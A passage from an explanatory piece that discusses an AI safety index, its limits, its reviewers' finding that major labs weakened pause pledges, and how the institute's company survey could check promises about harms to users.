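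The institute also has its own policy views. One of its indicators, in a different area, is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. A company could disagree with that policy and still be careful with vulnerable users. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* warns that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs, and says they are more useful for judging a company's governance than for choosing a product.

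The index provides better evidence on whether labs keep their promises in general. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement. Those pledges concerned the most severe risks, for which the labs have their most formal rules. Moving emotional dependence into a catastrophic-risk framework would therefore not by itself ensure that labs kept their promises about it.

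The institute could help check the promises about other harms through the survey it already sends companies to fill gaps in what they publish. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all answered the latest one. The institute could ask them whether a problem with a model's behaviour towards users has ever delayed or stopped a launch, and what the evidence was.
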